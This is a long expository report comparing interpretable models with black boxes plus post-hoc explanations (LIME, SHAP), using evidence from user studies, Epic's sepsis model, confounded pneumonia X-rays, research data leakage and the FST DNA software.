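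Two findings from late 2026 suggest that ordinary language models may be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. The paper argues against the standard view that a single neuron mixes several unrelated concepts and that looking at neurons one by one is therefore nearly useless. Anthropic's "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

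Reading neurons in this way doesn't reduce accuracy, because it doesn't change the model. But knowing each neuron's function is far from enough to follow how a model reached an answer. If an answer depended on 20 neurons chosen at random, and each had a 90% chance of having one main function, all 20 would have one in only about 12% of cases. Real answers involve many more neurons, and a person would also have to understand how they combine. These models are therefore still black boxes by this report's definition, although researchers have a better starting point for understanding them.

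### When one or two points matter

For tables with named features, a good additive model usually comes within about half a point (0.005) of AUC of boosted trees, and within about two points (0.02) of the best foundation models when AUC is around 0.9. The gap is likely to be smaller with noisy outcomes or scarce data, and larger with many rows, many features and strong interactions. For images, the loss ranges from nothing to several points, depending on whether experts can name the concepts that matter. For general-purpose text, requiring a fully readable model means giving up most of what current models can do.

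A one-point gap in accuracy is often too small to detect. Suppose two models disagree about a tenth of cases. With 1,000 test cases, chance alone makes the measured difference in accuracy vary by about one point in either direction. A true one-point difference stands out clearly only with about 4,000 cases. Many hospitals have fewer patients than that with a given disease, so choosing a black box because it scored one point higher may mean giving up a readable model without gaining any accuracy.

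When a gap of that size is real, its importance depends on how many decisions the model makes and how much harm each mistake does. It would hardly matter in a model that recommends films. In the kidney study, a gap of just over one point meant nearly 300 more wrong decisions among 21,574. Of the kidneys that had reasonable quality scores but went to waste, the rules flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079. Not all of the additional 159 would have reached a patient, but some might have, and a patient who misses a kidney may not get another chance.

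A difference in AUC may also come from a part of the ranking that doesn't affect any decisions. If a bank approves the safest 60% of applicants, a black box that beats an interpretable model only at ordering the riskiest 10% will approve the same people. The bank should compare the two models at the cutoff it will use and count the decisions that change.

Finally, a readable model can expose faults in the data, such as the missing heart rates in the pneumonia records, and correcting them may recover a point or two of accuracy. But a hospital may not find any such fault. If it has looked and there is still a real gap in accuracy between the two models in cancer screening, it has a good reason to use the black box, at least for the cases on which the models disagree.

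## Whether explanations are faithful and help people catch errors

When a hospital has good reason to use a black box, its doctors must still decide whether to act on the output. As a compromise, many developers keep the accurate model and add an after-the-fact explanation of each output. Cinà and colleagues defend such explanations in medicine, although they would choose a simple, readable model whenever possible. The compromise works only if the explanations match what the model computed and help the people who read them make better decisions.

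### How LIME and SHAP explain one output

Suppose a lender's black box gives an applicant a 40% chance of repaying. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains that output in four steps:

1. Make, say, 1,000 altered copies of her application, with slightly different debts, incomes and so on.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
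4. Fit a linear model to the black box's outputs on these copies.

The weights of the linear model are the explanation. If debt has a weight of −0.5, each extra percentage point of debt lowers her predicted chance by about half a percentage point, for applications close to hers. LIME only has to run the black box, so it works on any model. But someone must choose how different the copies should be and how quickly their weight falls with distance, and the explanation can change with these choices.

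SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the average output over all applicants and divides the gap between that average and this applicant's output among her features. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among players who earned them together. Imagine that the black box has only two features, years in the job and debt. To see the effect of her debt alone, SHAP keeps her debt, fills in other applicants' years in the job, and averages the outputs:

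| Her own values used | Average output |
|---|---|
| neither | 70% |
| years in job only | 60% |
| debt only | 65% |
| both | 40% |

If SHAP adds her years in the job first, they take off 10 points and her debt then takes off 20. In the other order, her debt takes off 5 points and her years in the job then take off 25. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives −17.5 points for the job and −12.5 for the debt. These add up to −30 points, the gap between 70% and 40%.

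SHAP's figures always add up in this way, but they can still mislead. On their own, the two features would take off only 15 points in total. The other 15 come from the combination of a short time in the job and a high debt, and SHAP splits them equally between the two features without showing that the combination matters. If the applicant's debt were replaced with other applicants' debts, her output would average 60%, a gain of 20 points, but SHAP's figure might lead her to expect a gain of only 12.5 from reducing her debt.

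Ten features can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so software that calculates SHAP values relies on shortcuts or samples. Mixing one person's values with another's can also create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the job. A dishonest lender could build a model that detects these impossible applicants and treats them fairly, which would hide how it treats real people. Cinà and colleagues accept that SHAP is open to attack and repeat the advice to exclude unrealistic cases from the calculation.

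### Why a perfect explanation would replace the model

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the black box on every input, a lender could use the explanation instead. If it matches on 90% of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a reader who cannot tell which inputs those are has reason to doubt the explanation every time.

This argument is strong against a simple model that approximates the whole black box, but weaker against an explanation of a single output, which can be right about one applicant without being able to score the next. But such an explanation is of little use unless it also holds for similar applications, since the applicant wants to know what would happen if her debt were lower. LIME and SHAP can both be wrong about how the output would change.

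Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a black box's outputs almost perfectly while using different features. Her example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of the features, and found that race had an effect even after controlling for age and criminal history. It concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

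An invented score shows how this can happen. The score depends only on age: it is 10 at age 20, and 4 at ages 40 and 60. The six people below belong to two groups, and group A is younger. The best-fitting linear model with terms for age and group is:

```
score = 11 − 0.15 × age + 1 (if in group A)
```

| Group | Age | Real score | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 9 |
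| A | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 4 | 2 |

The linear model adds a point for belonging to group A, although 40-year-olds in both groups have the same real score. A straight line cannot follow the bend in the effect of age, so the group term absorbs part of the error. COMPAS scores in Broward County also seem to be nonlinear in age, and black defendants there were younger on average, so ProPublica's model could contain the same error. Nobody outside the company can confirm that it does. The higher rate of false alarms for black defendants is a separate finding, based on counting errors, not on a linear model.

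Rudin would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because a judge who hears the word "explanation" will think it describes the original model's calculation. The change would be sensible and have no drawbacks.

Explanations of images often leave out even more. A common kind highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with highlights for two possible labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The highlights show which parts of the picture the network used but not why those parts indicated a dog. Cinà and colleagues concede much of this, noting that when an explanation highlights a kidney on a scan, a doctor cannot tell whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. They consider health records more promising, because a doctor knows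 what a glucose level means and can judge whether it should matter.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, a study from September 2026, measures fidelity by using the explanations alone to make predictions. For SHAP, it plots each feature's attributions against the feature's values across many past cases. It then averages the attributions within each of 20 bands of values to produce one curve per feature. To predict a new case, it reads a number off each curve and adds them up. It fits only a constant to the data, so a good prediction must come from the explanations.

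Suppose the curves for the lender's black box show −11 points for a debt like the applicant's and −15 for her time in her job. The rebuilt prediction is 70 − 11 − 15 = 44%, but the black box gave 40%.

The study covers 13 tabular data sets and four types of black box. It scores the rebuilt predictions against the real outcomes, using AUC, on the eight data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. It also scores them against the black box's own outputs, using R², on all 13. An R² of 1 means the rebuilt predictions match the black box's outputs perfectly, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing its average output.

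| Predictor | AUC, real outcomes | R², black box's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 | 1 |
| Additive model trained on the data | 0.900 | |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.80 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.70 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.883 | |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.54 |

Partial dependence, an older method, sets one feature to the same value for everyone, averages the black box's outputs, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve. The study proves that if the features are independent, adding up these curves gives the best additive summary of the black box. SHAP did better when features were related, as they usually are in real data.

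The study concludes that its results are some evidence against Rudin's position. A hospital could keep the black box's higher accuracy and still get explanations that convey nearly as much about the task as an additive model. But the AUC column measures how well the explanations predict patient outcomes, not how closely they match the black box's outputs, and the SHAP curves miss a fifth of the variation in those outputs.

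The missing part also matters more than its size suggests, because it includes the black box's advantage over the additive model. According to the study, the black box performs better because it uses combinations of features, which separate curves cannot show. A hospital satisfied with the curves could use the additive model, which has a slightly higher AUC than the SHAP curves and needs no separate explanation.

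The test makes SHAP and LIME look worse than they are. Averaging their attributions into curves discards details about individual cases, for which SHAP's figures add up exactly. LIME scores low partly because its standard settings shrink its weights, and rescaling its curves raises its R² to 0.76. The test does detect bad explanations, since shuffling the SHAP curves lowers their R² from 0.80 to −0.42. Two established measures of explanation quality failed a similar check. They give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and they scored a deliberately damaged explanation above the intact one about two times in three.

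The study had no human participants, so an explanation that spreads its information over 40 features could score well and still be useless to a doctor.

### Pricing flats with a clear model

The best-known experiments on whether people benefit from seeing inside a model used a simple linear model, so fidelity was not an issue. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments. Participants used the model to help them estimate the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, and the model had two features for some people and eight for others. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

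In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and learned the real price of each. They then saw 12 new flats. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly best at guessing its predictions, so they understood the model, but they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have made their estimates for ordinary flats more accurate, because the model was better than the average participant on those flats.

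The last two flats were meant to expose a flaw in the model, which added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. One was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's predictions for both were far too high. On the invented flat, people who could see the weights corrected the model less than those with a black box, even though the weight that caused the error was on their screens. On the real flat, they also made worse estimates than the black-box group, and people who had no model did best.

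A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave similar results. The other two experiments suggest that people had overlooked the extra bathrooms because they were busy reading the weights. When people estimated the prices before seeing the model, those shown the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note saying that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The eight-feature model with visible weights produced the worst estimates, which supports Rudin's preference for short models.

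These results cast serious doubt on the assumption that a readable model lets its users catch its errors. Their scope is limited, however, because they depend on two flats and one type of mistake, and the participants were not estate agents. They also suggest an easy remedy, since warning users about unusual cases, or asking for their own judgement first, may help more than showing them the model.

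### Clinicians with a biased model

Doctors can also miss a model's mistakes, even though they know far more about their patients than the online volunteers knew about flats. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested this in 2023. According to HealthDay (2023), the researchers showed clinicians nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two cases without AI as a baseline. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) adds that the clinicians worked in 13 states and saw six AI predictions, with or without explanations, chosen at random.

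Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Patient Safety Learning's summary under the same title (2023) reports that a normal model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the drop. On these figures, if more than about 28% of a hospital's predictions came from models as biased as these, its clinicians would diagnose more accurately without AI.

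The explanations showed that the biased models relied on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians had this evidence and did not use it, so the problem was not low fidelity. Perhaps they would have examined a real patient more carefully than a written case, but they would also have had less time.

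### Newer trials and meta-analyses

Explanations that use a profession's own terms may help more. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. Their system had learned from dermatologists' annotations to name the warning signs that dermatologists look for and mark them on the image. The doctors' balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles they identified correctly, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. The effect was small, at 0.29 standard deviations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists performed better, 20 performed worse and 22 performed the same.

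A gain of 2.8 points amounts to less than half an image per doctor. The doctors also saw the explanations only after diagnosing the same images without them, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. A fairer design would have shown half the doctors the explanations first.

A study of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans had a less encouraging result, although its stages also came in a fixed order. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the relevant parts of the scan. The last increase amounts to about seven of the 875 readings and was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

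*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in local clinics, none of which tested whether clinicians understood the AI's explanations or decided differently because of them. Fifteen did not mention explanations, and only two showed any to clinicians.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have produced results similar to those for the neurosurgeons. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. In comparisons involving 4,589 participants, people did better with AI and explanations than with no help. But in comparisons involving 7,706 participants, explanations added little to the AI's prediction alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the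 true benefit may be smaller. It made no significant difference whether the explanation listed important features, gave similar examples, or described what would change the result.

An average near zero could hide some explanations that help and others that harm. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) used 74 earlier studies to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When people had explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). When people had explanations and learned the right answer after each case, the combination did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better.

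This makes sense, because people who never learn the outcome cannot learn when an explanation points to an error. But the evidence is thin, since only ten of the studies gave such feedback and none compared people with and without it in the same experiment. Some other difference between the studies may be responsible. Feedback also has to include relevant cases. The people pricing flats were shown the real prices of ten flats during practice, but all ten were ordinary, and this did not prepare them for the flat with three bathrooms.

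Feedback is also easier to get in some jobs than in others. A dermatologist gets a laboratory result for every mole she removes, but a lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The explanation must also contain something the person does not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. When people were trying to spot deception, all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. When they were judging whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative, none helped much. The paper attributes this to the explanations adding little to what people could work out by reading the review. It recommends first testing people without explanations to see what they miss, and then choosing explanations that supply it.

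One recent result contradicts the experiments on flats. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports with the help of AI. When both the person and the AI had been wrong, people moved towards the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong one. They may have reconsidered because the explanation was unconvincing. The clinicians in Jabbour's study also saw bad explanations, but their accuracy did not recover. Nobody has yet shown which conditions account for the difference.

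### Reasons longer than they need to be

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, argue that people often can't find the reason for a prediction by reading the model, even if it is a decision tree, though defenders of interpretable models usually assume they can. They define a good reason as a set of facts that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, where every fact in the set is needed for that guarantee.

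One of their examples is a decision tree trained on positions in noughts and crosses. For one position, the path from the top of the tree to the answer tests five features, so the obvious explanation of the prediction lists all five. But two of them are enough, because if those two stay the same, all eight combinations of the other three lead to the same answer. The tree tests those three because they matter for other positions, and few people would notice from reading it that they are unnecessary here.

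On some data sets, an average of about 60% of the facts on a path were unnecessary in one type of tree, and about 50% in one type of rule list. In a published tree for diagnosing heart disease, at least ten of the 19 tests on one path are redundant.

Rule lists can mislead in the opposite direction, because the rule that produces a prediction may not be the full reason for it. Suppose a list begins:

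```
if A and B, predict yes
else if C, predict no
```

Someone with C but not A gets a "no", and might give C as the reason. But someone with A, B and C gets a "yes", so the complete reason has to include the absence of A or B. Saying what would change a prediction can be even harder. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that even deciding whether any change of features would change a rule list's prediction is NP-complete, the same class as finding the best decision tree.

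This criticism is correct, but it applies mainly to long models. All three CORELS rules for predicting arrest give the same answer, so having more than three prior offences is enough to explain a person's prediction. Anyone can also see how a different record would change the result. A redundant reason is less harmful than an unfaithful one, because every fact on the path is true and the path does lead to the answer. Software can also remove the unnecessary facts from a tree's or rule list's reasons in a fraction of a second and prove that the shorter reason is correct, a guarantee that LIME and SHAP do not offer. Explanation methods may therefore work best on models that are already interpretable.

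### Developers, doctors and applicants

Most of these experiments, including the one on pricing flats, tested people who had to make one decision at a time. A developer looking for bugs can study explanations of thousands of outputs, look for a pattern, and test her suspicion by changing the data and running the model again. A misleading explanation may waste a few hours of her time, so low fidelity is less dangerous for her, and the poor results with clinicians are weak evidence against using explanations in development. The researchers who saw that the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective, for example, were examining the whole model without time pressure.

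Developers need to check their tools. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports that LIME's standard software, in one mode, stores the weights twice, once with the signs reversed. The reversed copy is the more obvious one, and a developer who reads it gets every explanation backwards.

A doctor with one patient cannot run a thousand tests to decide whether to rely on an AI's output. Cinà and colleagues suggest that she treat an explanation like any other test result and compare it with the rest of the evidence. If the AI treats a laboratory value as harmless and she finds it worrying, she has a reason to disregard the AI. This is reasonable, but Jabbour's clinicians had that kind of opportunity and mostly missed it. Doctors also differ in what they need from an explanation. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a specialist performing an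 endoscopy may need to see where the suspicious tissue is and which features count for and against a diagnosis, while a pathologist needs evidence in the tissue that she can trace. Their patient needs to know in plain language what the result means, how certain it is, and whether it changes the options.

A rejected loan applicant is the least able to check anything, because she cannot run the model and the lender chooses the explanation. Different explanation methods can give inconsistent accounts of the same output, so a lender could pick the one that makes it look best. European law may entitle her to an explanation, but a list of SHAP figures would be a poor one, since in the earlier example it would understate how much she could gain by reducing her debt.

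It would be more useful to tell a rejected loan applicant what would have changed the decision. The lender can find this out by running the black box on altered versions of her application until one passes. Because the answer comes from the model itself, it is exactly true of the model, and Rudin's objection about fidelity does not apply. People may also find such answers clearer. In a randomised experiment with 118 non-experts, explanations of this kind beat LIME and another method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this experiment as the most rigorous of the studies it covers.

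But those participants were not trying to get a loan. An applicant cannot act on being told that she would have been approved if she were ten years older. There may also be dozens of other changes that would have worked, but the lender mentions only one. If the lender retrains its model before she applies again, it may refuse her even though she has done everything it asked.

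## What testing finds and what looking inside finds

Explanations are one way to check a black box. A hospital can also test the model on patients whose outcomes are already known and count the mistakes, or have someone inspect the code, the training data or the weights. Testing works even when a model is secret or complex, because the tester needs only inputs and outputs. But some faults make a model perform better in a test than it will in use.

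### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Epic Systems supplies medical-records software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

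When a score of 6 or more counted as an alert, the model flagged 18% of patients. It caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and missed 1,709. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 460. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic developed the model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated each case from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team discounted alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis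 was imprecise and of little clinical use.

A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients shows how much the timing matters. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives three results for the same model and patients, which differ only in the scores that the researchers counted. The table sets them beside the other tests:

| Model and test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's own figures | 0.76–0.83 |
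| Version 1, Michigan, 2021 study | 0.63 |
| Version 1, Michigan, 2024 study, all scores | 0.87 |
| The same, only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| The same, only scores from before a blood culture order | 0.53 |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2026 study | 0.65–0.84 |
| Version 2, the same four systems | 0.82–0.92 |

An AUC of 0.53 is barely better than guessing. Doctors order a blood culture when they already suspect an infection, and the model's inputs included antibiotics, so much of its apparent predictive ability probably came from the existing suspicions of the doctors it was supposed to warn.

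Testing exposed this fault without anyone seeing inside the model. Inspection might have exposed it sooner, because the first version, though secret, was a simple logistic regression. A doctor who saw the list of inputs could have questioned the inclusion of antibiotics before any hospital used the model, but only a test could have measured how much they mattered.

One hospital's test does not show how well a model will perform elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model and reports an AUC of 0.65. AUCs at individual sites have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse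 in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

Epic released a second version in 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits. The new version did better at all four health systems, and its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores recorded before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

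The new version, a set of boosted trees, is more opaque than the old one and performed better. But Epic had also corrected its methods, and each health system had tuned the model on its own records, so the switch to trees may explain only part of the improvement.

A hospital still cannot simply copy another's cutoff. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Among 1,000 patients at Michigan, the model would catch about 25 of 41 cases and raise about 160 false alarms. The test also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients fell ill in the first hour without a blood count, when Epic considers the scores unreliable. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

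An alert with a low AUC may still be useful. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients whose clinicians could see Epic's warnings got antibiotics sooner, and spent more days alive and out of hospital, than patients who had usual care. MetroHealth was assessing its own programme, but unlike the AUC studies, it measured outcomes that patients care about.

### X-rays that gave away the hospital

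The Epic model's main fault appeared when researchers changed which scores they counted. Other faults appear only when a model is tested on patients from somewhere new. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

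The network's AUC was 0.931 on the two hospitals' images together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. This can happen because AUC compares pairs of images, and in the combined test the two images in a pair often came from different hospitals. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. More than nine in ten of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, while about eight in ten of those without it came from the NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, has an AUC of 0.861.

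Zech and colleagues then trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from both. They also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai's rate was 99 times the NIH's, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on the training hospitals and worse elsewhere.

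Heat maps helped to show which parts of an image identified the hospital it came from. They highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, although most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. A network could even separate Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without a mistake. The researchers looked through the images to learn why, and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the system stored the emergency images with their colours inverted.

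Reading the training code would not have revealed the fault, because the code worked as intended and the fault was in the data. The network had nearly seven million weights, too many for anyone to read. It took an outside test to raise suspicion and a look at the images to explain the fault.

Outside tests have limits too. Indiana supplied only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true AUC there could plausibly lie between 0.745 and 0.885. More seriously, some misleading signs exist in every hospital. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network might learn to spot the tube and pass every outside test. It would miss the untreated patients, who need it most. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records was a fault of this kind, and someone had to inspect a readable model to find it.

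Such a fault can be hard to remove even when it is known. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* describes an attempt to remove known clues, such as differences in patients' ages and in the position of the lungs. The networks could still identify where an image had come from.

### Leakage in research code

Data leakage, which inflates a model's score, is a fault in the test itself. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort it into eight types, which fall into three groups:

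- Researchers fail to keep training and test data apart. They may have no separate test set, leave duplicates in both sets, or use the test cases when they fill in missing values or choose features.
- The model uses a feature it should not have, such as prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure.
- The test cases differ from the cases that the claim is about. For example, they may come from earlier years than the training data, include the same patients, or leave out borderline cases of autism, which are the hardest to diagnose.

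Suppose a data set has 1,000 features, each set by a coin toss, and a researcher looks for the ones that best match the outcome in 20 test cases. About six will match in at least 16 cases by luck. A model built on one of these will appear at least 80% accurate when tested on the same 20 cases, although it would do no better than chance on new cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews in which researchers had reported such errors in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and listed 294 affected papers. By May 2024, the running list at Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The share of all papers with the problem is unknown, since nobody has checked most fields. The totals are probably undercounts, because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

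Kapoor and Narayanan examined research that predicts civil wars to see what reading the code adds. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models such as random forests clearly beat logistic regression, and all four contained leakage. One filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two misused a data set whose missing values had already been filled in, and the last used features that stood in for the outcome.

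Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the analyses. In three papers the complex models were no longer better, and in the fourth their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had affected the logistic regressions too, but the complex models had gained more from it. Some of the accuracy that people credit to black boxes may come from errors like these, although four papers in one field are too few to tell how much.

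Running the original code would not have exposed the problem, because it would have reproduced the published figures. Testing on new data would have exposed it eventually, but civil wars are rare. One of the other papers had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, so the margin of error on its AUC of 0.85 ran from 0.66 to 0.95. Reading the code is the practical option when outcomes are this rare, since researchers relying on testing alone might have waited decades for enough new wars.

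Kapoor and Narayanan also offer a check that takes less work, a 21-question form in which researchers justify each feature and explain how they kept the test data separate. They report that the form would have caught the errors in all four papers, but they already knew what those errors were. Without the code, a reader also cannot tell whether the answers are true.

### A hidden routine in DNA software

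The best record of what code review can find comes from software that analyses mixed DNA samples. These programs follow rules that people wrote, not rules learned from data, but courts have treated them much like black boxes. The programs report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability if he did not. A ratio above 1 is evidence that he contributed.

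New York City's medical examiner developed one such program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. For years the office refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a confidentiality order, until a federal judge ordered access in 2016. The first outsider to review it, Nathan Adams, found a routine that contradicted the laboratory's testimony and published articles, according to Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*.

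FST calculates a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome and multiplies the ratios together. The routine discarded a place whenever the frequencies of the variants found there added up to 97% or more in any of four population groups. Suppose that 14 places give a combined ratio of 500 and the last gives 0.1, which favours the suspect. The full result is 50, which the laboratory called "moderate" support for the prosecution. If the routine discards the last place, the result is 500, or "strong" support, and nobody in court would know that a place had been left out.

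The laboratory had added the routine in 2011, after it took FST offline to fix a problem. It did not tell the state commission that had approved the program. In 2017 an official said the laboratory had not needed to, because the change did not affect the method.

After the judge made the code public, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (*The Right To Confront Your Accusers*) ran FST with and without the routine on the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The routine discarded data from 104 of the mixtures. In 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed to the mixtures, it changed the verbal label 36 times. It made FST exclude three people it would otherwise have correctly linked to a sample, and link one it would otherwise have excluded.

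They also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed. By their figures, FST wrongly linked someone to a sample 23 times in 28,000 comparisons, both with and without the routine. However, five false links occurred only with the routine and five others only without it. A validation study that only counted false links would have found no difference, although the routine could affect which innocent people were linked to a sample.

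The team had an interest in finding harm, since it included Adams and two members of the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants. Yet it called the number of affected samples modest and found no evidence that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage the defence. These findings are more believable because they do not help the team's side, and anyone can repeat the test with the public code. FST is no longer in use, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*.

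The developers of STRmix, one of the two programs of this kind that American laboratories use most, draw nearly the opposite lesson. They say that every coding error they have been involved with in such software was found by testing the software, using it or recalculating its results. In their account, reading the code helped only after an unexpected result had drawn attention to a small part of it. They argue that code review alone might also have missed famous failures elsewhere, such as the faults in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

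This is useful evidence about how programmers find accidental errors, but weaker evidence that outsiders need not read the code. Few outsiders have been able to read it, so we would expect few errors to have been found that way. Testing also depends on somebody noticing that a result looks wrong. The Federal Judicial Center points out that there is no true likelihood ratio to compare a program's answer with, so 500 instead of 50 may not look odd to anyone. The developers also have an interest, since their work is easier if courts accept tests instead of the kind of access that the judges ordered in *Pickett*.

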